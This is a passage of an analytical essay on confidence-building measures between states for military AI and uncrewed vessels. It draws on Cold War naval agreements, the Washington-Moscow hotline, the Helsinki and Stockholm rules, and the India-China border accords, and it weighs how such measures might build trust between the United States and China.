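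A navy could falsely mark a remotely piloted vessel as autonomous so that other ships kept their distance. Honest markings could also mislead, because a vessel may steer itself but leave firing to a human, and may switch between modes during a voyage. Accidents have sometimes happened because operators misunderstood their own automated systems, and a foreign captain would know far less about them. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misread could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

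A narrower signal avoids part of this difficulty. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the naval analyst Thomas Shugart, recommends that uncrewed systems be able to signal that their operators have lost control. Ships that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require already show two red lights, one above the other. If the American vessel displayed and broadcast an equivalent signal, the captain would have reason to attribute its turn to software and not read it as a threat from Washington.

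Anyone jamming the link would also learn from the signal that the jamming had worked and that nobody could intervene if they seized the vessel. A navy might accept that risk in peacetime, but it would surely switch the signal off in a war. A navy could also fake a loss of control to excuse a deliberate intrusion.

### An agreement on incidents between autonomous systems

The most developed proposal is for rules on how autonomous systems behave when they meet other forces. Horowitz and Scharre call it an international autonomous incidents agreement and model it mainly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies. They also draw on prize law, which developed from the twelfth century onwards and governed which ships a warship or privateer could attack, how vessels identified themselves, and how captors treated cargo and crews. A captain months from home was autonomous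 in that the government could neither supervise nor recall the ship.

The AI version would set rules for air and sea encounters, and could add notice of deployments, regular consultations between militaries and a hotline. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz gives more weight to the agreement as a forum for sharing information about deployed machine-learning systems. He suggests building it on the existing US-China talks about maritime incidents.

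In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, and the drone was lost. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out that these actions would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had been a crewed aircraft. A rule that also covered uncrewed aircraft would have given Washington a clear breach to protest, but it probably wouldn't have saved the drone. Shugart doubts that any confidence-building measure would have prevented the collision, because such a measure can't stop a state that wants to break it.

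His own plan has three stages, each of which builds on the one before.

1. The United States declares rules for its own uncrewed systems. Allies and partners that follow the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a naval code from 2014, make similar announcements. The American declaration reserves the right to suspend the rules at any time.
2. Washington and Beijing use their existing maritime talks to negotiate a minimal set of measures for uncrewed systems, which either side may suspend.
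3. The two countries negotiate a fuller agreement. They provide working radio frequencies between crewed and uncrewed craft, refrain from blinding each other's navigation sensors or control links, and fly uncrewed aircraft so as to minimise hazards to others. They also agree to carry no nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. Either side may exempt its systems from everything except the nuclear rule for as long as it needs.

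Under the third stage, the captain could call the vessel on an agreed frequency, although a vessel with no link to its operators could give only an automated reply. The rule against interference would make jamming a breach. If the Chinese navy had a record of keeping that rule, the American operators would have less reason to suspect an attack when they lost the link.

In return, commanders on both sides would give up some freedom to crowd and harass. The exemption clause lets them take that freedom back at will, which makes the agreement easy to both sign and abandon. CNAS (2024) reports that scenario exercises pointed to this weakness, suggesting that the measures might not work in a full-blown crisis. Drones may even be valuable in a crisis, because a government can use or lose one with less at stake than with a crewed ship. Shugart therefore hopes the measures will help in ordinary times,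 by preventing crises. He also warns that a violation during a crisis could give the other side a reason to escalate, which might make the rule worse than no rule.

Horowitz and Scharre consider rules ideal when each side would hurt itself by breaking them, as with driving on the right. They suggest a "shoot-second posture" as a possible example. If every navy programmed its vessels to fire only when fired upon, and said so, the result could be stable. But rules can break down when incentives change, as they did with submarines. Prize law required a submarine to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which exposed it to attack, and in the First World War the rules gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare.

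The record between the United States and China is mixed. Dangerous encounters continued despite the maritime safety agreements the two countries signed in 1998 and 2014. But in 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, argued for confidence-building measures that would include military AI, also using the 1972 agreement as his example.

### Why outsiders can check behaviour but not code

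The patrol ship's radar can measure the American vessel's course, speed and distance without help from the United States, but it cannot show how the vessel's program set them. An agreement can therefore use a rule such as "stay at least 500 metres from other ships", because both sides can record compliance. A rule that a human must approve every shot is much harder to check, since a shot looks the same from outside whether a person or a program ordered it.

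Shugart sorts possible subjects for an agreement by whether outsiders can check them. Outsiders can often check where an uncrewed system is, how it moves, what lights it shows and sometimes whether it carries weapons. They can also compare its broadcast position with what their own sensors detect. They cannot readily check whether it is autonomous or remotely piloted, which state controls it, how many others are in the area, or what it will do if attacked.

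The shoot-second rule is weaker than it first appears, because nobody can confirm compliance until somebody fires. Shugart also lists the ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft as unverifiable, but he recommends it anyway. The best argument for it is probably that neither navy wants to lose track of a nuclear weapon.

Evidence about routine behaviour can build up. Suppose Chinese ships encounter one type of American vessel 300 times and it keeps its distance every time. If it failed to keep its distance in 1% of encounters, the chance of that record would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. An observer could therefore be fairly confident that the true rate was lower than 1%.

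That confidence extends only to encounters like those observed, with the same software. An update might suddenly change the vessel's behaviour, and 300 uneventful encounters are little guide to what it would do after a collision. A navy could find out by provoking it, and Shugart notes that a rival may do this to learn how an uncrewed system is programmed to respond. To the vessel's operators, such a probe might look much like harassment.

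### Limits on where and how states use AI

Some proposals would restrict capability directly. States could bar autonomous systems from certain areas, such as a demilitarised zone, an airliner route or waters that two countries claim. Such a zone in the South China Sea would have prevented the encounter.

The United States would give up a lot, because it would lose surveillance and might appear to accept China's claims. China could object too if the zone implied that Chinese ownership was in doubt. Horowitz and Scharre recognise that governments will find it hardest to agree on such a rule in the places that most need it. They expect it to work best where both sides already admit that a dispute exists and have other measures to keep their forces apart. Shugart would consider a zone only if the ban were limited to armed uncrewed systems. Unarmed patrol vessels could then enter, but a state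 could find it hard to detect small craft that broke the rule.

The Straits Times describes proposals by Sisson and Jiang to limit cyber operations. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled attacks on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare infrastructure. A state that accepted these limits would give up automatic counter-attacks on such targets, so it would respond somewhat more slowly. In the South China Sea, the limits would matter if the United States had software that answered suspected jamming with a cyberattack on Chinese command networks.

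Cyber operations have no outward behaviour to observe, so rules for them can't be checked the way rules at sea can. The victim may detect an intrusion and even trace it to a country, but cannot see whether a person started it. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise each government could use the phrase for a different degree of autonomy. A government's promise that only people can start such an attack might also make its rival less inclined to believe that software started one by mistake. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

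The table lists the measures roughly in order of how much they require of a state, from making statements to accepting limits on what it can do.

| Measure | What a state would do | Danger it addresses | What it reveals or gives up | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing test procedures | Describe how it tests AI systems | Rushed testing | General methods | The state may not follow them |
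| Common testing standards | Test to agreed criteria | Rushed or poor testing | Methods a rival can copy | Nobody can enforce or check them |
| Joint civilian safety research | Let scientists work together | Unreliable AI | Knowledge with military uses | Benefits are slow and indirect |
| Dedicated hotline | Explain an incident as it unfolds | Retaliation for an accident | Very little | Nobody answers, or nobody believes the caller |
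| Incident notification | Report failures and planned deployments | Accidents that look deliberate | Locations and weaknesses | Reports are missing, late or wrong |
| Marking by degree of autonomy | Show lights or broadcast signals | Doubt about who is in control | How the system is operating | Signals are false or misunderstood |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Follow rules for encounters | Collisions and misread manoeuvres | Some freedom to manoeuvre | A state breaks or suspends the rules |
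| Closed areas | Keep some or all autonomous systems out | Encounters in disputed places | Presence and surveillance | States disagree about territory |
| Human control of certain cyberattacks | Require a person to start them | Attacks that no one ordered | Speed of response | Outsiders cannot see who started an attack |

### What states told UNIDIR

There is some evidence about which of these measures governments would accept. In late May 2024 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) invited delegates from selected states in every UN regional group to a closed workshop. Puscas gave them a list of possible measures, and they scored each from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for acceptability, meaning political feasibility, and again for the good it would do. These are the average scores for the options closest to the proposals above, and for the options that scored highest and lowest on acceptability.

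| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold Track II talks between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Have national experts discuss safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
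| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Set up a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates tended to find measures more acceptable when they expected them to have less impact. National strategies, shared testing practice and academic talks all scored higher for acceptability than for impact. Principles for high-risk uses, which could include a promise to refrain from some of them, had the highest impact score but a middling acceptability score. The code of conduct, which could contain rules of the road for autonomous weapons, scored near the bottom for acceptability. Puscas suggests that some states might hesitate to promote a code because they are holding out for a treaty on such weapons.

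Talks between armed forces did well on both criteria. They require a state only to attend, and they let officers ask about a specific system in private. American and Chinese officers could have discussed in advance what an uncrewed vessel does when its link fails. Horowitz and Scharre caution that such talks are hardest to hold when mistrust is high, which is when they would help most.

The differences between the scores are small, and Puscas warns that a larger group might have answered differently. The workshop's rules kept the delegations anonymous, so the averages can't show what the United States, China or Russia would accept. The options did not include hotlines, markings or closed areas.

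### Helping a rival build better weapons

The more successful the measures on testing are, the more they also strengthen rival militaries. If the Chinese navy learns from American publications how to test its uncrewed vessels properly, those vessels will cause fewer accidents in peacetime, but they will also work better in a war against the United States. Horowitz and Scharre raise this objection to their own proposals and don't settle whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

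Helping China improve its testing is worthwhile when *aL* is greater than *wE*. Here *a* is the amount by which better Chinese testing lowers the chance of an unintended war, and *L* is the American loss in such a war. *w* is the chance of a deliberate war over the same period, and *E* is the extra loss the United States would suffer in that war because Chinese weapons were more reliable.

In an example with invented numbers, an unintended war would cause losses of 1,000, and helping China test its weapons better would lower the chance of that war by 0.1 percentage points, for an expected benefit of 1. If the chance of deliberate war is 5% and better Chinese weapons would add 10 to the losses in that war, the expected harm is 0.5, so helping makes sense. If the chance of deliberate war rises to 15%, the expected harm is 1.5, which exceeds the benefit. A government that expects to fight will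 therefore want its rival's weapons to fail, even though both sides are then more likely to cut corners on testing.

One reply is to share only general information, such as how the approval process works, and withhold the technical methods. This reduces *E*, but it probably reduces *a* too, because advice too vague to improve a weapon may also be too vague to make it safer. Publishing such information would then be worthwhile only if it reassured China about American testing.

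The United States may do better to share technical knowledge more selectively. It could share methods for making a vessel stop safely when it loses contact, which prevent accidents without adding much to the vessel's ability to sink ships. It could still withhold methods for making target recognition work in fog or under jamming, since these improve both safety and lethality. The two categories will sometimes overlap, because software that copes well with unfamiliar conditions is useful in both peace and war.

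The effect of American help also depends on how much a rival would learn without it. Armed forces have their own reasons to want weapons that work, and China has proposed a system of testing and assessment for military AI. If Chinese engineers would soon develop the same methods on their own, American help would add little to either the danger or the safety.

An enemy's unreliable weapon may miss its target in battle, but it may also hit a neutral ship or keep attacking after a ceasefire. The case for helping an adversary prevent failures is strongest for failures like the last two, which could start or prolong a war that neither government wants.

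### When openness exposes a weakness

Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off between reassuring a rival and showing it where to strike. An agreement is possible only if the least openness that would convince the rival is no more than the most that the state can allow without endangering itself.

With military AI, it seems hard for a state to prove its restraint without exposing how its systems work. To prove that an autonomous vessel would never fire first, the United States could let Chinese engineers study its software, but they would also learn how the vessel recognises a threat and how to fool it. Even then, they would have no assurance about the next update. The United States could instead make a public statement, which would expose nothing about the software, but Beijing would have little reason to believe it.

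The weaker side depends more on secrecy, so its *s* is likely to be lower. Shugart reports that China tends to see verification as an advantage for the stronger party, and that some Chinese experts believe the United States misused arms control inspections against the Soviet Union. China also tends to want trust before verification, while Western governments usually hope that verification will create it.

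American sceptics have the opposite worry, that an agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China, and they can point to China's poor compliance with a 2015 cybersecurity agreement. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler reply in a 2026 CNAS article that Washington already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without constraining American capabilities. Their argument applies to commitments that match existing policy, but not to something like a closed area in the South China Sea.

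The best way to address Coe and Vaynman's problem is to choose measures for which *r* is already low. Under an incidents agreement, each navy can use its own radar, which it would be running anyway, to check whether the other's vessels keep their distance. Neither has to open its software to the other, which is the agreement's main advantage over an inspection scheme or a promise about programming.

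Even so, a predictable vessel is easier to exploit. A patrol captain who knows that the American vessel always turns away at 500 metres can force it off course day after day without touching it.

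## How limited measures are supposed to build trust

Few of the measures proposed for military AI would prevent many accidents by themselves. Supporters often defend them as building blocks, so that a hotline or an exchange of test procedures is worth having partly for what it may lead to. The 2021 CNAS report uses the term for unofficial talks between experts and an informal code of conduct. The term can mean three different things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

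- The measure is useful in itself. A rule against mock attacks prevents collisions whatever the two governments think of each other. The evidence would be fewer or milder incidents than would have happened without the rule.
- The measure makes the next agreement easier. Negotiators can reuse its wording, its procedures and the people who run it. The evidence would be a later agreement that borrowed from the first and that the same governments had been unable to reach before. Two agreements in a row prove little, since one cause may have produced both.
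- The measure changes what rivals believe about each other. The evidence would be records of officials who came to think the other side less hostile because of how it had carried out the measure. Failing that, it would be a government that stopped preparing for an attack it had earlier expected.

Conclusion A is that limited measures will build understanding and trust as well as lower the risk of war. A fall in collisions would establish only part of this, because two countries can follow rules for avoiding collisions for years and still distrust each other.

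### How trust might grow

The simplest mechanism is repetition. As in the repeated version of the testing game, each side behaves well because it expects the other to respond to any breach. The political scientist James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* reports that he found a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that unilateral restraint was rare. This is good evidence that reciprocity sustains rules, but it does little to show that states trust each other, since a state may keep a rule for decades only because it expects punishment for breaking it.

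In 1962 the American social psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy to begin reducing tensions when neither side trusts the other. Psychology textbooks such as Macmillan's still teach it under the name GRIT, for Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction.

1. A government announces that it wants to reduce tension and describes a small step it is about to take.
2. It takes the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything, and in a way the rival can check.
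3. It invites the rival to respond in kind, and continues with further small steps for a while even if no response comes.
4. If the rival reciprocates, the government takes a somewhat larger step. If the rival exploits the opening, the government retaliates, but only enough to restore the balance.

The government keeps its ability to defend itself throughout, so no single step puts it in serious danger. The announcement matters because rivals can easily misread an unannounced gesture. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines. The Americans expected this to reassure the Chinese team, who instead thought the carrier was now better placed to attack and harder to hit. An announcement might have helped, though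 a suspicious team could have taken it for part of a deception.

The usual example of Osgood's strategy is John F. Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963, in which he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, Moscow stopped jamming American broadcasts, and by August the two governments and Britain had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. Progress had stalled by the autumn. West Germany objected to further steps, an American election was approaching, and both superpowers continued to test underground.

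### Why a small first step may teach a rival nothing

The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), treats trust as the belief that a rival would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A friendly gesture should change that belief only if a hostile state would have been less likely to make it.

The testing game described earlier illustrates this in simplified form. Suppose a trustworthy state has stag-hunt payoffs and a hostile state has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so the hostile state gets 5 from rushing alone, while a trustworthy state would get 3. If each state thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is trustworthy, which is below the two-thirds threshold, both rush.

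Suppose the two states first play a smaller round, with every payoff multiplied by a fraction *s*. Trustworthy states test in the small round, and test again in the main round only if both sides tested in the small one. A hostile state must choose between rushing from the start and testing once to deceive its rival. Any other hostile state is assumed to rush from the start.

- Rushing from the start brings 0.4 × 5*s* + 0.6 × 2*s* = 3.2*s* in the small round. It also gives the state away, so it gets only 2 in the main round. The total is 2 + 3.2*s*.
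- Testing first brings 0.4 × 4*s* = 1.6*s* in the small round. In the main round, the state gets 5 if it has fooled a trustworthy rival and 2 otherwise, which is worth 3.2. The total is 3.2 + 1.6*s*.
- Deception stops paying when 2 + 3.2*s* ≥ 3.2 + 1.6*s*, which means *s* ≥ 0.75.

The first step therefore has to be at least three-quarters as large as the main round, but no larger than it, because a trustworthy state would find a larger step too risky. If *s* were only 0.1, a hostile state would expect 3.36 from deceiving its rival and 2.32 from revealing its hostility, so it would cooperate at first and its rival would learn nothing. The numbers are invented, and different ones would change the threshold.

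Most confidence-building measures look like very small first rounds. A hostile government can install a hotline or attend a workshop on software testing while giving up almost nothing. Kydd's reasoning suggests that such measures may be useful but will reveal little about intentions unless states go on to take steps that would require a hostile state to make real sacrifices (economists call these costly signals).

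### Officers and experts

People can also come to trust each other by working together. When a Soviet delegation came to Washington in May 1973 for the first annual review of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the airline lost the delegation's luggage. The Soviet admiral, Vladimir Alekseyev, came to breakfast in the previous day's clothes and demanded to know where it was. His American counterpart, J. P. Weinel, told him on impulse that the Americans had not finished searching it. According to Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

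Weinel prepared his officers carefully, telling them not to boast or look for secrets, to listen as much as they talked, and to accept that the Russians might be right. The two navies kept what they said at these reviews confidential, so an admiral could admit a pilot's mistake without embarrassing his government. The trust was real, but it was limited to a few men who shared a profession, and neither admiral decided whether his country went to war.

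Track II dialogues, in which experts meet without speaking for their governments, are another way to build trust. The CNAS report notes that some of these experts may later enter government and take what they learned with them. For example, Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow went to Moscow in late 1960 for a Pugwash conference, which brought together scientists from both blocs, and within weeks both were working for Kennedy. On AI, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua with helping to prepare the American and Chinese governments' 2024 meeting in Geneva.

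Limited measures are supposed to build trust by making the next agreement easier. This is hard to check, because governments that are about to talk officially tend to encourage unofficial talks too. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West. But Kimmel points out that political crises have repeatedly cut off the official dialogues that were meant to follow.

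### The hotline

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct link. A telegraph cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The link carried only text, which gave leaders time to choose their words and translators time to work accurately.

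The United States used the hotline during the Middle Eastern wars of 1967 and 1973. On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the United States sent aircraft from a carrier to help. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders what the aircraft were for, so that they would not think the aircraft were joining the war. This is a good example of a measure that is useful in itself, because the message was true, easy to send, and reached Moscow while the aircraft could still cause alarm. But no one can tell how many wars the hotline prevented.

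The hotline has a longer but narrower record as a building block for later agreements. Lonergan traces a line from it to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, created 24 years later in 1987, through which the two governments exchange notifications. In 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Each addition gave the governments another channel for messages but did not limit what either could do.

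### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly got in each other's way and sometimes collided, while aircraft flew low over the other side's decks. The United States proposed talks in 1968. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two navies signed an agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The Federation of American Scientists summarises the agreement's main rules as follows.

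- Ships avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations, and do not manoeuvre where traffic is heavy.
- Ships that are watching the other navy keep far enough away not to endanger or embarrass it.
- Nobody simulates an attack, launches objects towards the other side's ships or shines lights on their bridges.
- Pilots approach with caution and do not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Ships signal their intentions when they are close to one another, and give warning when submarines are exercising nearby.
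- Each side gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- Naval attachés pass on reports of incidents, and delegations meet every year to review them.

The negotiators of the U.S.–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement succeeded partly by leaving out what they could not settle. The Soviet navy wanted fixed minimum distances, but the American navy refused, and an article from the U.S. Naval Institute found the two sides still disagreeing 45 years later. The United States also insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submarines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

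Participants agree that the Incidents at Sea Agreement worked. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that the frequency of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He was building a larger fleet to fight the Soviet one, so he had little reason to flatter Moscow. Winkler, the historian who has studied the agreement most closely, also describes a substantial drop in its first decade.

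The available counts are less impressive than the participants' account. According to Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler's 2017 history lists about 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972 and more than 300 since then. That is about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year from 1972 to 2016. But the later figure includes encounters with the Chinese navy, and the agreement gave officers a procedure for reporting minor incidents that might earlier have gone unrecorded. The totals also don't measure severity. They therefore neither confirm nor refute the participants' account.

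The agreement led to a few others. At the first review, the delegations drafted a protocol, signed in May 1973, under which each side also promised not to simulate attacks on the other's merchant ships. In 1989 the two governments signed a broader agreement on dangerous military activities, and several other Western navies made their own incidents-at-sea agreements with Moscow.

From 1986 onwards the Soviet Union proposed many further naval measures, including notice of exercises, limits on their size, and areas closed to anti-submarine forces. The United States consistently refused, according to *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building* (Lacy 1991), a study for RAND, an American research institute. The United States depended on the sea more than the Soviet Union did, and so would have given up more. Lacy adds that even harmless exchanges of information risked leading to unacceptable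 demands. A government that expects one agreement to lead to another it dislikes has a reason to refuse the first.

### From Helsinki to the treaty on conventional forces

The best case for starting with limited measures and building on them comes from Europe. Thirty-five states agreed at Helsinki in 1975 to tell each other about large military exercises, and at Stockholm in 1986 they made the rules much stricter.

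| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | The host may invite them | The host must invite them if 17,000 troops take part |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km wide along the border | Everything west of the Urals |

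The inspections were the main novelty, because Soviet governments had long treated inspection on their territory as a form of spying. In August 1987 American officers inspected an exercise near Minsk, and that December the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, with far more intrusive inspections. In November 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the treaty on conventional armed forces in Europe, which limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks and 20,000 artillery pieces and relied on data exchanges and inspections to check compliance.

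The later agreements clearly borrowed from the earlier ones, but it is much less clear that they depended on them. The two alliances had negotiated over conventional forces in Vienna since 1973 without reaching an agreement, although the Helsinki rules were in force for most of that time. Then the Soviet leadership changed. Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985, accepted inspections in 1986, and in December 1988 announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without waiting for a treaty. Kydd attributes the West's trust in Gorbachev to large concessions of this kind, which a government planning to attack would not have made. Stockholm may have shown both sides that inspections were bearable, and so saved the later negotiators some time.

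### The war scare of 1983

By the autumn of 1983 the hotline had existed for 20 years and the Helsinki rules for eight, and the two navies had held annual reviews for a decade. These measures did not prevent one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. In November NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which staffs rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack, and Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert.

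Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. An American intelligence review in 1990 concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put relations on a hair trigger. The Helsinki rules did little to help, because they applied to troops in the field and Able Archer was mainly an exercise for headquarters staff. Neither government is known to have used the hotline to discuss the exercise.

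The naval agreement was also tested that autumn, with a different result. Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the airliner's wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's channel, and the harassment stopped. Ronald Kurth, an American admiral at the 1984 review, found the Soviet delegation eager to repair the damage. The agreement worked at sea, but what the admirals had learned about each other in ten years had not reassured the Politburo. Within weeks of these events, according to the more alarming accounts, Soviet leaders thought the United States might be preparing a nuclear attack.

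### The border between India and China

India and China have never agreed on where their Himalayan border runs. In 1993 they promised to respect the line that separates their forces, and in 1996 they added military rules. Neither side may open fire or set off explosions within two kilometres of the line. Each must avoid exercises near it with more than about 15,000 troops, and give notice of those with more than about 5,000. A 2005 protocol described what patrols should do when they meet.

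On the night of 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with stones, iron bars and clubs. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own. The agreements had not prevented the clash or stopped either government from sending more troops into the area that spring. But nobody is known to have fired a gun during the hours of fighting. When critics asked why the Indian soldiers had not used their weapons, India's foreign minister replied that they were armed but had not fired because of the agreements of 1996 and 2005. The CNAS report concludes that the rules probably kept the death toll down.

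The foreign minister was defending his government, so his explanation isn't conclusive. The rule against shooting also partly formalized a habit that both armies already had. The last fatal shooting on the border had been in 1975, more than 20 years before the agreement that forbade it. The agreement may have helped by turning the habit into an order that soldiers could remember under stress. It did not hold for long after the deaths. India gave its commanders more freedom to use firearms, and in September 2020 soldiers fired warning shots on the border for the first time in 45 years. Each government blamed the other.

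The measures do not appear to have changed what either army believed about the other. After a quarter-century of rules, notifications and meetings between local commanders, each still suspected the other of trying to take territory.

### Did the trust come first?

Governments may sign these measures because their relations are already improving. If so, the measures result from trust, and a state that adopts them without better relations will not get the trust it hoped for. The Atlantic Council's *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals* (2021) recommends using each agreement as leverage for the next, and observes that the calmest periods of the Cold War were those of détente and confidence-building. But détente could have produced both the calm and the measures.

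The dates fit this objection well. In 1968 Moscow turned down the American offer of talks on naval incidents, and it accepted in 1970, when détente was beginning. The resulting agreement was one of nearly a dozen that the two governments signed at the 1972 summit. The Helsinki measures were agreed at the height of détente, and the Stockholm measures after Gorbachev took power. India and China reached their border agreements after Rajiv Gandhi's 1988 visit to Beijing ended a long estrangement.

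Timing can also mislead because governments negotiate after a bad spell, and bad spells often end on their own. Redden and Saunders (2012) note in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* that incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell markedly in late 1968 and stayed low through 1969, although there was no agreement. They rose again in 1970 with a huge Soviet exercise. Since incidents had already fallen once without an agreement, some of the decline after 1972 may also have had other causes.

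One reply is that governments often sign out of fear. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when they hardly trusted each other. Redden and Saunders find three motives behind the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. One was détente. Another was that Soviet ships and aircraft had begun to spy on American forces around the world, which made them as easy to harass as the Americans were. The most important was probably the fear that a collision between crowded fleets could escalate before leaders could stop it. A Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that his admirals worried about young captains who lacked the skill to operate so close to the US Navy.

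A better reply is to look at what happens when relations worsen. If a measure only reflects trust, states should drop or ignore it once the trust has gone. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was tested in this way after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980, the United States counted six Soviet violations in eight days while the *Harlan County*, an American landing ship, was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review in Moscow. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that a Pentagon lawyer argued against this, because the review existed to deal with such violations and postponing it might let Moscow claim the United States had broken the agreement. The Americans attended but refused most of the parties, and their hosts kept reminding them that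 the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

*Cold War at sea*, Winkler's doctoral dissertation, records that the reviews continued every year through the early 1980s, by which time they were the only direct contact between the two armed forces. Lehman said in 1983 that when a pattern of Soviet harassment came up at a review, it stopped. The Americans, for their part, changed their procedures after the Soviet side complained about how American fighters approached its bombers. A general improvement in relations cannot explain these changes, because relations were not improving and each change followed a complaint about a particular practice. This is the strongest evidence that the measure itself helped change behavior. But it comes almost entirely from American naval officers and officials who were proud of the agreement. Soviet admirals also had a separate motive for keeping it, because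 no other Soviet service dealt directly with its American counterpart, and this gave the navy prestige at home.

The agreement held in those years because both navies still wanted to avoid collisions. It held less well when a government had a reason to risk one. In February 1988 the United States sent two warships through waters in the Black Sea that the Soviet Union claimed, to show that it rejected Soviet limits on their passage, and two Soviet ships rammed them. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over American destroyers. The navies still met, and the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reports a review held nine months before the invasion of Ukraine. Measures like this one can apparently survive without trust, but they depend on the shared interest described in premise A1.

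The Vienna Document, the successor to the Stockholm rules, did not restrain Russia once that interest had disappeared. On 11 February 2022, Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity to ask Russia what its troops were doing near the border. Russia did not answer, and it invaded 13 days later. In 2023 it announced that it would stop sharing data on its forces. Lonergan argues that departures from agreed behaviour can give early warning even when a measure deters nobody. Ukraine's unanswered request gave such a warning, although American intelligence agencies were already publicly predicting the invasion.

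## What the United States has agreed with China and Russia

The United States and China began making confidence-building agreements only after the Cold War, and China has suspended its participation more readily than the Soviet navy did. The two countries have rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but none were written with autonomous systems in mind. Their presidents have also endorsed a few sentences about AI since 2024. The United States and Russia have no known agreement on military AI.

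### The agreements of 1998 and 2014

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultation Agreement. It committed the two sides to meet regularly and talk about safety but, unlike the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, contained no rules for captains or pilots. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The Americans landed their damaged plane on the island, where China held all 24 of them for 11 days. American diplomats spent the first hours telephoning Chinese officials, who did not answer.

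The ministries added a direct telephone line in 2008. In 2014 they signed two memorandums, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on how ships should behave when they meet. They extended the second to aircraft a year later. Under its rules, captains and pilots should keep a safe distance, tell the other side what they are doing and avoid simulated attacks. Neither memorandum is legally binding. Most of the encounters arise because China objects to American surveillance near its coast, which the United States considers lawful, and the memorandums did not settle that dispute.

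Dangerous encounters continued. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years. China blames American patrols for these incidents, but the Pentagon released video of several.

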